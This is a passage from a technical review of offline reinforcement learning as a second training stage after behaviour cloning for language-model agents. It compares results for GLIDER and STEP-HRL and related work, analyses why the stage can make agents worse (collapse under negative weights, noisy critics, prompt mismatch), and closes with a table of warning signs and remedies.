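Logs are rarely perfect because human experts make mistakes. Even with a flawless expert, $C^*$ can rise above 1 if test tasks start from different states from those in the logs. Kumar and colleagues identify several conditions under which offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning in these cases.

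**Few critical states.** A state is critical if only a few of its actions lead to a good result. While the agent in the remote-control task is searching, all untried drawers are about equally good to open, so those states aren't critical. A WebShop state where the agent can buy a product is critical, because buying ends the attempt. In non-critical states, the offline method can quickly learn from the rewards which actions are good enough and settle on any of them, while cloning still copies the bad actions in the log along with the good ones. The formal result covers tasks with about one critical state per attempt. It also requires the log to contain every action in every state a minimum number of times, which no log of text commands does.

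When rewards are sparse and an attempt earns at most 1 in total, a single mistake can lose at most 1, however long the task is. This lowers the bound for cloning by a factor of $H$, the task length. Together with a tighter penalty, it lowers an earlier bound for conservative offline learning by a factor of $H^2$. But the proof assumes that values are computed exactly from a table, so passing a single final reward back through 29 steps adds no error, whereas a neural critic would add errors along the way.

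**The second stage should beat cloning on long tasks if the log is imperfect.** Only the first term of the cloning bound grows with $H$, and it is zero for a perfect log. The second term also contains $H$, but $N$ counts steps, so $n$ attempts of $H$ steps give $N = nH$ and the term becomes $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. This is consistent with later theory by Foster and colleagues, in which a fixed number of demonstrations from a consistent expert is equally effective on long and short tasks. In their experiments, as the horizon grew, the cloned policy's error stayed the same on a simulated walking robot and fell slightly on an Atari game.

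**Noisy data.** Kumar and colleagues also show that offline reinforcement learning on a noisy log can outperform cloning on an equally large expert log. If the log covers the steps that the best policy takes often enough, the bound for offline learning grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$. However, the setting that produces $\sqrt{H}$ cancels $N$ out of the largest term, and at $H = 30$, $\sqrt{H}$ is about 5.5, well above the maximum loss of 1. The result therefore describes how the bounds grow and doesn't predict any agent's error. One way they suggest to get such data is to clone first and store the cloned policy's attempts, as GLIDER and STEP-HRL do.

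Kumar and colleagues tested the idea with conservative Q-learning on a simulated robot arm. Each task is named after its stages, and the figures are success rates. All the logs for a given task were the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data, untuned | The same, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
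| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The gains from noisy data are very large, but the untuned results matter as much. Across all 11 expert datasets, which also included mazes and a robot hand, untuned conservative Q-learning did worse than cloning on nine and better on one. After tuning, it did better on eight. The tuning used no further attempts in the environment, and the comparison favoured cloning by using its best checkpoint from the whole run. The theory therefore describes what a well-tuned method can do. A developer who runs the second stage with default settings may well get a worse agent than the cloned one.

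### Joining good segments of different attempts

Offline reinforcement learning can also combine attempts that are each partly bad, which researchers call stitching. Take two logged attempts at the remote-control task:

- Attempt A puts the first remote control in the armchair in four commands. It then opens the same three drawers until the step limit and earns 0.
- Attempt B leaves the first remote control on the sofa and then on the dresser, and gets it to the armchair only at step 24. It then opens each untried drawer in turn, finds the second remote control in the tenth, and finishes at step 47.

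Joining the start of trajectory A to the end of trajectory B would take 27 commands. Cloning only the successes drops A, which failed, and teaches B's slow opening. A critic trained on the return that followed each action does no better. With a discount factor of 0.99, it values A's opening at 0, because A failed, and B's at 0.63.

Bootstrapping can combine A's opening with B's ending. Both attempts reach the same situation, where the first remote control is in the armchair and the agent is there empty-handed. B shows that this situation can be worth 0.80. That value passes back along both attempts, so A's opening is now worth 0.77 and B's is still worth 0.63.

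Kumar and colleagues prove that when the logged behaviour rarely takes its best available actions, repeated rounds of improvement like this can beat a single round, by a margin that grows with the length of the task. On seven Atari games with noisy data, a method that improved on the logged policy only once did much worse than conservative Q-learning, even though the researchers had tuned it with live attempts.

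Stitching is difficult for a language-model agent because the two attempts must reach a common state. If the state is the whole history, attempts A and B never share a state again after their first different command. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes language tasks as tree-shaped, and in a tree only one path leads to each point. The critic can then stitch the attempts only if it gives similar values to similar histories, and its loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

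STEP-HRL's short summaries help here because they would be almost the same in A and B after the first delivery. Splitting the task into subtasks also does some of the stitching, even without bootstrapping, because A's four good commands complete their subtasks and earn the executor its reward of 1 although the whole attempt fails.

Even a critic that values both openings correctly has little effect at the settings GLIDER and STEP-HRL use. At a temperature of 0.95, the difference between the openings' values, 0.77 and 0.63, gives A's opening 16% more weight than B's. A policy that fits the weighted data would choose A's opening 54% of the time, while the algorithm in the theorems would choose it every time.

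### Where the theory does not fit language models

The number of states is the worst problem. ALFWorld's 3,211 training demonstrations contain roughly 43,000 steps. If every history is a separate state, there are at least as many states as logged steps, so the term $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ is at least $H$. For a 30-step task, the error bound is then at least 30, even though the error cannot exceed 1.

The assumption that an agent acts randomly in unfamiliar states also fits language models poorly. A cloned agent in a new kitchen will usually open the fridge to look for food, because it learned from other kitchens and from its pretraining. For ALFWorld's unseen rooms, the coverage coefficient is infinite, since the best policy visits states with no logged steps. Results on unseen tasks depend entirely on generalisation, which the analysis leaves out. Kumar and colleagues list learned function approximation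 as the gap to fill.

Foster and colleagues allow for generalisation, at least for cloning. For a consistent expert and a total reward of at most 1, their bound is $\log|\Pi|/n$ up to a constant, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the model could represent and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and 3,211 demonstrations, $\log|\Pi|/n$ is about 0.004.

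A real network can represent far more policies. An adapter of a million 16-bit numbers has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 million, which makes the bound useless again. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the cloning loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* points out that this is impossible for neural networks, and that nobody seems to have studied how much the remaining error matters.

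So a developer cannot use the bounds to predict how large the gain will be for an agent. The reasoning behind the cloning bound's first term still applies to agents, though. Cloning copies the flaws in the logged behaviour, and rewards can correct them only if the log also contains better behaviour.

### Results with and without each stage

Hu and colleagues trained versions of GLIDER with one stage removed and tested them on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. In the versions without a hierarchy, a single agent writes every command without a planner. Scores are out of 100.

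| Agent | Cloning only | Offline RL only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 44.50 | 50.43 | 53.62 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 48.11 | 55.98 | 61.29 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 50.17 | 57.12 | 68.34 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, no hierarchy | 41.88 | 50.16 | 53.94 |

The second stage raised the cloned agent's score at every model size, by 9.1 points for the smallest model and 18.2 for the largest. Without the hierarchy, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 12.1 points. The hierarchy added 14.4 points to the full system's score at that size, but only about 5 points at 1 billion parameters and 4 at 3 billion. Hu and colleagues found that the results ranked in the same order with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

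The test set has 211 tasks. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of around 40 points, the average over the set has a standard error of about 3 points. The gains over cloning are much larger than that, but the smallest model gains only 3.2 points from using both stages instead of offline reinforcement learning alone, a difference that could be noise.

Zhen and colleagues also found that removing the second stage from STEP-HRL lowered its scores on unseen ScienceWorld tasks with all three of their main models. They write that their cloned agent already beat the existing methods, which include GLIDER. If that holds for this test set, the second stage added at most 9.5 points with Llama-3-8B, since GLIDER scored 68.34 and the full STEP-HRL scored 77.81. That is about half of what the second stage added to GLIDER. The smaller gain would make sense if STEP-HRL's summaries already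 fixed some of the mistakes that GLIDER's second stage had to correct.

### What else changes between the stages

GLIDER's cloning stage trains only on expert demonstrations, while its second stage trains on those demonstrations and twice as many new attempts. The ablation therefore changes the data and the algorithm at once. It also changes the amount of training, because the second stage processes 2.4 times as many examples as cloning, though at a tenth of the learning rate.

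The version with only offline reinforcement learning also relies on cloning. Cloned agents collected two thirds of its log, and its nearly flat weights keep it close to plain cloning. Its 7-to-8-point lead over plain cloning at 8 billion parameters may therefore come largely from the bigger log. GLIDER's score also changed a great deal with the ratio of expert to collected attempts, which suggests that the data accounts for much of the effect.

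It is unclear whether STEP-HRL's ablation has the same problem. Zhen and colleagues state that all versions trained on the same step-level data. If the cloning-only version also cloned the collected attempts, the comparison isolates the effect of the critic's weights. But their description of the cloning stage mentions only expert demonstrations, and "the same data" could mean only that the records had the same format.

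A developer could clone the successful extra attempts, which doesn't require a critic. Earlier results suggest that this would recover part of GLIDER's gain. Cloning an agent's own successes added between about 1.5 and 7 points in Lan and colleagues' experiments and at most 4.2 in the work that introduced ETO, while the second stage added 12.1 points to GLIDER without a hierarchy. On the phone tasks used to test Digi-Q, however, cloning successes accounted for about 60% of the total gain. The agents, models and logs differ across these cases, so the results give only a range.

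Cloning only fully successful attempts may also be too strict a baseline for GLIDER. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to boil apple juice collects a thermometer and a pot, finds the juice, and puts it on a stove that turns out to be broken. The attempt fails with a score of 0.72, although three of its six subtasks succeeded. A fairer baseline would clone every successful subtask, including those from failed attempts, and would need no learned values.

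Better evidence for the critic comes from an experiment that held the data fixed. In *VLM Q-Learning*, Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models on two simple card games, using a log of random moves and untrained models' attempts. The models cloned everything in the log for the first few hundred updates. The researchers then switched on a filter that dropped any token whose estimated advantage was not positive. Success rose to match or exceed the reference score of an earlier method that cloned first and then practised live. Because the data did not change, the gain must have come from the filter, the further training, or both.

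A second test used a log of 340,000 browser actions from four models, with many of the actions deliberately spoiled by irrelevant commands. The weakest of the four models was fine-tuned on this log with and without the filter. The filtered version came closer to the largest model's performance than the unfiltered one did.

Theory favours the second stage most when the log is poor, as both of these were. GLIDER's log is one third expert data, and about five sixths of STEP-HRL's attempts succeeded. Grigsby and colleagues note that when the data is uniformly good, advantages shrink towards zero, and a noisy filter then amounts to cloning random parts of the dataset.

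In Zhen and colleagues' temperature tests, 0.95 gave the best final score and higher values did worse. Raising the temperature moves every weight towards 1, so the drop suggests that the critic's weights contribute something. However, the weights are already nearly equal at 0.95, so raising the temperature further should change little, and some of the difference may be variation between training runs.

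Separating the critic's effect from the data's would take three runs that start from the same cloned agent and use the same log and number of updates. The first would use the advantage weights, the second would set every weight to 1, and the third would set the weight to 1 for steps in successful subtasks and 0 for the rest. The variants differ by only a line or two of code. Neither group's ablations include these runs, and both cover only ScienceWorld, so there is no comparable breakdown for ALFWorld, where the expert demonstrations leave less to correct.

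## When does the second stage make the cloned agent worse?

The second stage starts from an agent that already works, so a bad run can make it worse. This happened in two cases described earlier. AWR with Digi-Q's critic did worse than the cloned agent on phone shopping tasks, and Agentic-DPO without its anchor did worse than cloning with varied formats. Researchers seldom publish runs like these, so most of the evidence on causes comes from ablations and from related work on code, mathematics and robots.

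### Logs that contain no alternatives

Hu and colleagues varied the logged data used in GLIDER's offline stage and tested the 8-billion-parameter agents on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. The last row of the table comes from their separate ablation.

| Log in the second stage | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 29.7 |
| Collected attempts only | 36.0 |
| One part expert, two parts collected | 68.3 |
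| No second stage (cloning only) | 50.2 |

Hu and colleagues compare the mixtures with one another but not with the cloned agent. Comparing the reported scores suggests that a second stage on expert data alone lowered the agent's score by about 20 points, and one on collected attempts alone lowered it by about 14. This assumes that every run started from the cloned agent. They do not say so, but it is likely, because the 1:2 mixture's score matches that of the full two-stage system.

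An expert log doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. In one of GLIDER's demonstrations, the task is to find an animal and take it to a red box in the kitchen. The expert picks up a turtle egg outside, types "open door to kitchen" although the door is already open, and then walks in. Walking in completes the subtask and gives the executor a reward of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the useless command has a value of 0.99. If every logged attempt does the same thing there, the state value is also 0.99 and the advantage is 0. The second stage then copies the useless command with a weight of 1, exactly as cloning does. If the agent walked straight in during one logged attempt, that action would have a value of 1 and the useless command's advantage would become negative.

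The missing alternatives explain why expert data brings no gain, but they do not explain a loss of 20 points. With every advantage at zero, the second stage is just more cloning. Even if the critic were off by 0.5 in either direction, GLIDER's temperature of 0.99 would keep the weights between 0.6 and 1.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that expert data is too homogeneous to cover the states an agent meets in unseen tasks, but that limits the cloned agent too. The extra passes over the same demonstrations may have caused overfitting, and the critic may also have disturbed the parameters it shares with the policy. No experiment separates these possibilities, so the 29.7 result is a reason for caution about expert-only logs, but a poor measure of how much harm they usually do.

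The score for collected attempts alone is low because the agents that produced them were only partly trained. GLIDER weights all steps almost equally, so the policy learns to copy the bad steps nearly as strongly as the good ones and drifts towards the behaviour of those weaker agents.

Varied attempts help the critic only if some of them succeed. Two of GLIDER's collected attempts at boiling apple juice reach the same broken stove. In one, the planner gives up, and in the other it sets the subtask "Find other stove to heat apple juice" but makes no further progress. Both earn 0 from that point on, so the critic can't learn from them that the second plan is more sensible. It would need a third attempt that completed the task elsewhere, such as the one in STEP-HRL that carried a pot to the foundry.

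Zhen and colleagues found the same pattern with STEP-HRL. A mixture of expert and collected attempts worked better than either source alone, and the agent did best with about twice as much data as the experts had supplied. Further attempts brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to redundant and low-quality records. They do not say whether the single-source runs did worse than the cloned agent.

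A developer can check for this problem before training by counting the states, or groups of near-identical summaries, for which the log contains at least two different actions with different results. If there are few such states or groups, the remedy is to collect more varied attempts or to stop after cloning.

### Training too long or too fast

Extra training passes over a fixed log take little compute, but some losses become unstable after too many. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, studied this in code models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their log holds 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public archive of human-written solutions. Submissions that passed their tests earned +1, and failures earned between −0.1 for a wrong result and −1 for code that does not compile. Each training group contained four submissions to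 one problem, at least one right and one wrong. The runs lasted ten passes on a single GPU, and the longest took under six and a half hours.

The table shows how often each model's first answer solved a problem from MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. The results for each model come from the learning rate that Anand and colleagues picked as best.

| Model | Before training | Best | Passes to reach it | After ten passes |
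|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 4 | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 2 | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 1 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 5 | 57% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 4 | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 1 | 0% |

The 0.5-billion-parameter model had fallen from 48% to 0% by the seventh pass. The most worrying case is the largest Qwen model, which solved 64% of the problems before training and none afterwards. Only the smaller DeepSeek model stayed level, and only at a learning rate too low to change it much. At higher rates it fell from 56% to between 17% and 47%.

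These were base models that had not been through a cloning stage, so the study does not measure a second stage after cloning. It is still relevant because pretraining on human code has a similar effect to cloning, in that the models already tended to favour the tokens in the log when the study's training began.

The rise from 0% to 48% may also overstate what the smallest model learned. A companion paper, *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026), reports 36.2% on MBPP for an untrained model of the same family and size. In examples from the first study, the untrained model repeated the question and then wrote nonsense, so some of the smallest model's gain probably came from learning to answer with code at all.

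The learning rate and the number of passes had much the same effect. The next table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Learning rate | Best pass rate | Passes to reach it | Learning rate × passes | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 33% | 8 | 0.00008 | 23% |
| 0.00002 | 46% | 5 | 0.00010 | 2% |
| 0.00003 | 48% | 4 | 0.00012 | 2% |
| 0.00005 | 44% | 2 | 0.00010 | 1% |

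The best scores came at nearly the same product of learning rate and passes, and at 0.000002 the model never improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's best scores were less regular, falling at products between 0.00004 and 0.00010. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) derives a similar rule for online training on slightly outdated attempts. Under the conditions of its model, the learning rates of all the updates before a collapse add up to roughly the same total, however outdated the attempts are. Halving the learning rate would then delay a collapse without changing this total.

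### Why negative weights have no floor

Anand and colleagues' loss multiplies the log-probability of each logged submission by its advantage:

$$\ell(x, y) = -A \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the submission and $A$ its advantage. Training averages this loss over a batch. To compute the advantages, the method subtracts the group's mean reward from each submission's reward, then rescales the four results to a common spread. For example, rewards of 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1 give advantages of about 1.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so in every group the loss pushes some submissions down as hard as it pushes others up.

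For a token with an advantage of +1, the loss is lowest at a probability of 1, so raising the probability from 0.5 can lower the loss by at most 0.69. For a token with an advantage of −1, the loss has no minimum, because every tenfold cut in probability, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, lowers it by another 2.3.

The gradient makes this worse. A model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of $\log \pi$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-\pi$, so the upward push on a good token with probability 0.99 is only 0.01, while the downward push on a bad token with probability 0.01 is 0.99 and approaches 1 as the probability approaches 0. More training therefore does little for the good submissions but keeps suppressing the bad ones, and the changes spread through the shared weights to everything else the model writes.

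AWR cannot collapse in this way because its weights are always positive, so its loss cannot fall below zero. GLIDER and STEP-HRL, which use AWR, therefore avoid this failure, although they can still overfit if trained for too many passes. Second stages that use signed advantages, such as the REINFORCE version tried with Digi-Q's critic, are at risk. Clipped updates like Q-Evolve's limit the risk, but the limits reset when the developer replaces the old policy with the new one.

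### What a collapse looks like

Anand and colleagues looked for early signs of collapse. The variance of the advantages did not predict it, since it stayed constant in every run. They attribute this to the design of their groups, but constant variance is also almost inevitable with a fixed log, because the rewards never change.

The variance of the logged tokens' log-probabilities was much more informative. It ended below 0.12 in runs with learning rates of 0.000001 or lower, but at 3,224 (Qwen 1.5B) and 4,095 (DeepSeek 6.7B) in two runs that collapsed to 0%. Those values are standard deviations of about 57 and 64, so the model had made some logged tokens many orders of magnitude less likely than others. However, runs in which the variance never rose did not improve, and the best scores came while it was rising.

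Their other signal is the gap between the token the model prefers and the one in the log:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\max_{v} z_{t,v} - z_{t,y_t}\Big)$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in submission $i$, $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and $y_t$ is the logged token. A gap of 0 means that the logged token is always the model's most likely token. A gap of 5 at some position means that the most likely token is about 148 times as likely as the logged token.

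The gaps began near zero and grew during training for both correct and wrong submissions. In most models, the gap for wrong submissions grew faster. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores were poor throughout training when the gap was large early on, but they rose quickly and then collapsed when the gap started small and grew. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model stops learning from wrong submissions once the gap is large.

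They recommend stopping early, when the variance and the gap begin to climb steeply, but did not test a stopping rule. The best scores in the tables were chosen by checking the benchmark after every pass, so they show what a perfect stopping rule could achieve.

Replacing the data may also help. Anand and colleagues took the best version of the smallest model and continued training on different submissions to the same problems. The gap returned to nearly zero, and the pass rate rose from 42% to 46%. A second replacement gave 45%. The original run had reached 48% and its repeat only 42%, so the four-point gain is within the variation between runs. When they trained for ten passes on the first replacement set, the pass rate collapsed again, to 1%.

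### Outdated attempts and clipped ratios

Online training can show the same problem when it reuses each batch of attempts for many updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested an extreme case with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same question. They had a frozen 7-billion-parameter mathematics model write a large batch of answers, then made 1,024 updates on that batch. This is close to a short offline stage, except that the model wrote all the data itself.

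GRPO scales each token's update by the same probability ratio as Q-Evolve, and usually clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. With that range, the model's accuracy levelled off early because the ratios of more and more tokens reached the limit, and those tokens stopped contributing to its training. With a range from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

Before each collapse, the average ratio on tokens from below-average answers dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. Tian and colleagues prevented the collapse by ignoring the tokens that came after any token whose own ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Ignoring only the low-ratio tokens themselves did not prevent it, because their updates were already tiny.

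Suppose the tenth token of a 100-token answer has become 10,000 times less likely, while the other tokens' ratios are still near 1. The model would now almost never write the text that leads to tokens 11 to 100, yet it still receives full-size updates on them. The same problem occurs with an agent's failed attempts. Once the agent has learned not to put the remote control on the sofa, the later commands in that attempt come from a situation it no longer gets into, so making them less likely can only disturb useful behaviour. Tian and colleagues skip a below-average answer entirely as soon as the ratio for one of its tokens falls below the threshold. With this change, four rounds of 1,024 updates matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models, and training took about a third less time.

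Ordinary clipping is enough when the data is less outdated. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model was updated 32 times on each batch of answers to school-level word problems. Two versions with clipped ratios scored between 52.1% and 53.8%, about the same as the 52.6% from fresh data. Ignoring the age of the data gave 48.1% and 49.1% in two runs. Unclipped ratios gave 48.0% and 46.3%, because a few tokens with extreme ratios dominated the updates.

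A rapid fall in the entropy of the model's output is another warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so a rapid fall means the model is settling on a few outputs. In the GRPO experiments in *BAPO* (2025), entropy fell faster when the data was older.

### Tasks that cloning already handles

Offline reinforcement learning can also do worse than cloning without any collapse. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on CodeNet by either cloning or offline policy gradients, starting from the same model. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt pass rates on APPS+, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels. The exponential weights, like AWR's, turn each advantage into a positive number.

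| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| Cloning | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Offline, signed advantages | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Offline, exponential weights | 7.1% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

Cloning was better on the introductory problems, and offline reinforcement learning was better on the competition problems. When each model had ten tries at the competition problems, cloning lowered the share solved from 8.2% to 6.3%, and the signed version raised it to 11.5%. On MBPP, where the untrained model already solved 64.4%, neither method helped.

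Cloning may be enough for easy problems because their correct solutions resemble one another. The signed loss gives half of its weight to suppressing wrong solutions, which a model that already writes mostly sensible code doesn't need. This loss worked much worse for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, because a small model that seldom solves anything has to learn what to write before it can benefit from learning what to avoid. On the introductory problems, that model reached 1.9% with cloning, 1.7% with exponential weights, and at most 0.07% with signed advantages.

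Each of these models was trained by only one of the two methods, so the results do not show what happens when an offline stage follows cloning, but they suggest that an average score can hide losses on the easy tasks. A developer can record the cloned agent's score on each type of task and check whether the second stage lowers any of them. If it does, the developer could leave those tasks out of the second stage's logged data, though Wu and colleagues did not try this.

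### Critics that learn from a single final reward

When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, a critic can learn from final results or by bootstrapping. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which concerns robots, describes final results as too variable when there are few attempts, and bootstrapping as slow to pass the reward from rare successes back to the early steps of long tasks.

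Training a critic on a mixture of final results and one-step bootstrapping can work better than using either alone. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) tests this with agents that fix software. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mixture, with 1 for final results alone and 0 for one-step bootstrapping alone. The agents solved the most problems at 0.7. Their success also rose as the discount factor approached 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at turn 80 adds only about 0.0002 to the value at the first turn, far less than any realistic error in the critic. The critic guided a search while the agent worked and did not train a policy, so the best $\lambda$ for a second stage may be different.

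The temperature determines how much damage a noisy critic does to the policy. Take a log in which every action is equally good, so that all the correct weights are 1, and suppose that the critic's advantages have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The exponential weights then vary for no reason. Researchers measure the effect by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally reliable average:

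$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a temperature $\lambda$, the effective share of a large log is $e^{-(\sigma/\lambda)^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, this share is 96% at a temperature of 0.95, 69% at 0.33 and 1.8% at 0.1. At 0.1, a log of 10,000 steps would therefore be worth about as much as 180 steps chosen at random. The weights in GLIDER and STEP-HRL are nearly flat, so the quality of the critic makes little difference to them.

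*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tracks the effective sample size in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, using attempts generated several updates earlier. It attributes the collapse of training to updates dominated by a few examples. The weights there came from probability ratios, but a developer using AWR can log the effective sample size of the advantage weights for every batch, and raise the temperature or cap the largest weights when it gets low.

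Evidence that noisy critics harm language-model agents is mostly indirect. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) tests Retrospex, in which a critic trained with IQL rescores the actions of a cloned agent. Overall, Retrospex did much better than the untrained model. In some tasks, however, it did worse than an agent with unchanged weights that only had written reflections on its past attempts added to its prompt. Online training never did worse than that baseline. The comparison does not include the cloned agent without the critic, so either the cloning or the critic could be responsible.

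Some errors are systematic, so more data will not average them out. Suppose that STEP-HRL's executor reports its subtask finished after opening drawer 3, before it has found the remote control. The log may record that command as completing the subtask, and the critic will learn that opening drawer 3 is as good as picking up the remote control. The planner also moves on too early, so its next record starts from a state that does not match its plan. Hu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by checking the environment's reply, such as the message confirming that the agent has reached the kitchen.

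### One set of weights for several roles

In GLIDER and STEP-HRL, every role shares one set of adapter weights, so an update that improves the planner can also change how the executor writes commands. When Hu and colleagues adapted GLIDER to new tasks through live practice, they wanted to train only the planner but could not because the roles shared weights. They therefore kept training the executor on the old demonstrations at the same time to prevent forgetting.

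The critic can cause the same problem. Its heads are attached to the language model, and if gradients from the value losses reach the shared adapters, they change the policy too. Both systems train the critic at ten times the policy's learning rate. A developer can prevent this by stopping the gradients at the value heads, as Digi-Q in effect does by freezing the model under its critic.

The most direct test of an anchor is on robots, in *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. OGPO cuts each recorded attempt into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, and a vision-language model judges which segments of the failed attempts reached their goal. These labels become rewards, from which a critic estimates advantages, and the policy trains on the whole log with capped exponential weights. OGPO also uses an anchor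 like Agentic-DPO's, which adds ordinary cloning on the successful demonstrations.

In one study, removing the cloning term lowered success on both sets of tasks, and so did removing the reinforcement-learning term. The researchers conclude that the cloning term keeps the policy from drifting away from the movements it learned in pretraining. The cloning term also offsets the weight that the reinforcement-learning loss gives to actions in failed attempts.

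With both terms, OGPO raised the success rate of a model cloned from a few demonstrations from 77.1% to 97.1%. Cloning from the full set of demonstrations reached 96.9% without any critic, so the data may account for most of that rise. OGPO's advantage over the fully cloned model was clearer under disturbances to the robot or its surroundings, where it averaged 81.8% success against 76.7%. With a changed camera angle, however, OGPO scored 1.3 points lower.

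Among language-model agents, the best evidence for an anchor is the drop that Chen and Yuille saw without one.

### Commands and prompts that change form

A cloned agent has learned to write valid commands, and the second stage can damage that ability. If a failed attempt includes "open drawer 3" and the loss lowers the probability of the whole command, "open" and "drawer" become less likely even though only the "3" was a bad choice. Many good commands begin with those words, and some of the lost probability may go to words that begin no valid command. The collapsed code models may be an extreme case, since a 0% pass rate on simple exercises is what a model would score if it no longer wrote code that runs.

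The second stage can also make an agent worse when the prompt in training differs from the one in use. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, worked with a 9-billion-parameter model on $\tau^2$-bench, where an agent uses a company's tools to help simulated customers. The test prompt included a guide to the order in which the agent should call the tools. Training with DPO on prompts without the guide lowered the agent's average reward. After Tang added the same guide to the training data, DPO raised the reward from 0.338 to 0.355. The model had not gone through a cloning stage, but a cloned agent is open to the same mismatch.

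Tang built the 161 preference pairs from the points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions. Of 16 training configurations, the ones that improved the agent had a positive "chosen reward", which in DPO means that the preferred actions had become more likely than under the reference model. Where it was negative, the agent forgot skills. These runs had a larger gap between preferred and rejected actions, so a developer who watched only the gap would have chosen them. Likelihood displacement would produce this pattern.

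Despite the good average, the agent also did worse on some tasks with the best configuration. It did better on 28 retail tasks and worse on 18, and better on 12 airline tasks and worse on 7.

Training with the prompt the agent will see in use prevents the mismatch, and training with varied formats, as Agentic-DPO does, makes the agent less sensitive to it.

### Attempts that become too long

*FinTrace* (2026) reports that an agent scored slightly lower after the second stage than after cloning. The agent answers financial questions using 30 tools, many of which look alike. Its score is F1, which combines the share of needed tools it called with the share of its calls that were correct, on a scale from 0 to 1.

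| Model size | Untrained | Cloned | Cloned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The rejected attempts in the preference pairs were the cloned model's own. They often ended too early or missed a source of data, so DPO taught the models to explore further. The larger model benefited, but the smaller one called the wrong tools more often. These calls filled its context with unhelpful text, so it often ran out of room before it reached an answer.

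The drop of 0.02 is small enough to be chance, but the explanation fits how the data was built. The log contained attempts that stopped too soon and few that went on too long, so training did little to discourage going on too long. On $\tau$-bench, ETO helped the two smaller models and not the largest, so model size alone doesn't predict whether DPO will help. A more direct safeguard is to add preference pairs in which the rejected attempt wastes calls.

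### Causes, warning signs and remedies

Several of the remedies in the table have support from only one experiment, and each may have a different effect on a cloned language-model agent than it had in that experiment.

| Cause | Warning signs | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The log holds no alternatives | Few states with two different logged actions; advantages close to zero | Mix expert and varied collected attempts, or stop after cloning |
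| Too many updates with negative weights | Rising variance of log-probabilities; a growing gap on failed attempts; falling entropy | Lower learning rate, fewer passes, early stopping, clipped ratios, fresh data |
| Cloning already handles the task | Scores fall on easy tasks while the average holds | Compare each type of task with the cloned agent; use positive weights |
| The critic is noisy | Small effective sample size | Blend final results with bootstrapping; raise the temperature; cap the weights |
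| Subtasks end at the wrong time | Rewards for subtasks that the environment's replies do not confirm | Take the reward from the environment's reply |
| Several roles share weights | One role gets worse as another improves | Keep a cloning loss on demonstrations; stop value gradients at the critic |
| Commands or prompts change form | More invalid commands; preferred actions become less likely | Train with the prompt used in deployment; vary the formats |
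| Attempts become too long | More calls per task; more unfinished attempts | Add rejected examples that waste calls |

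## How can one tell without live trials whether the second stage helped?

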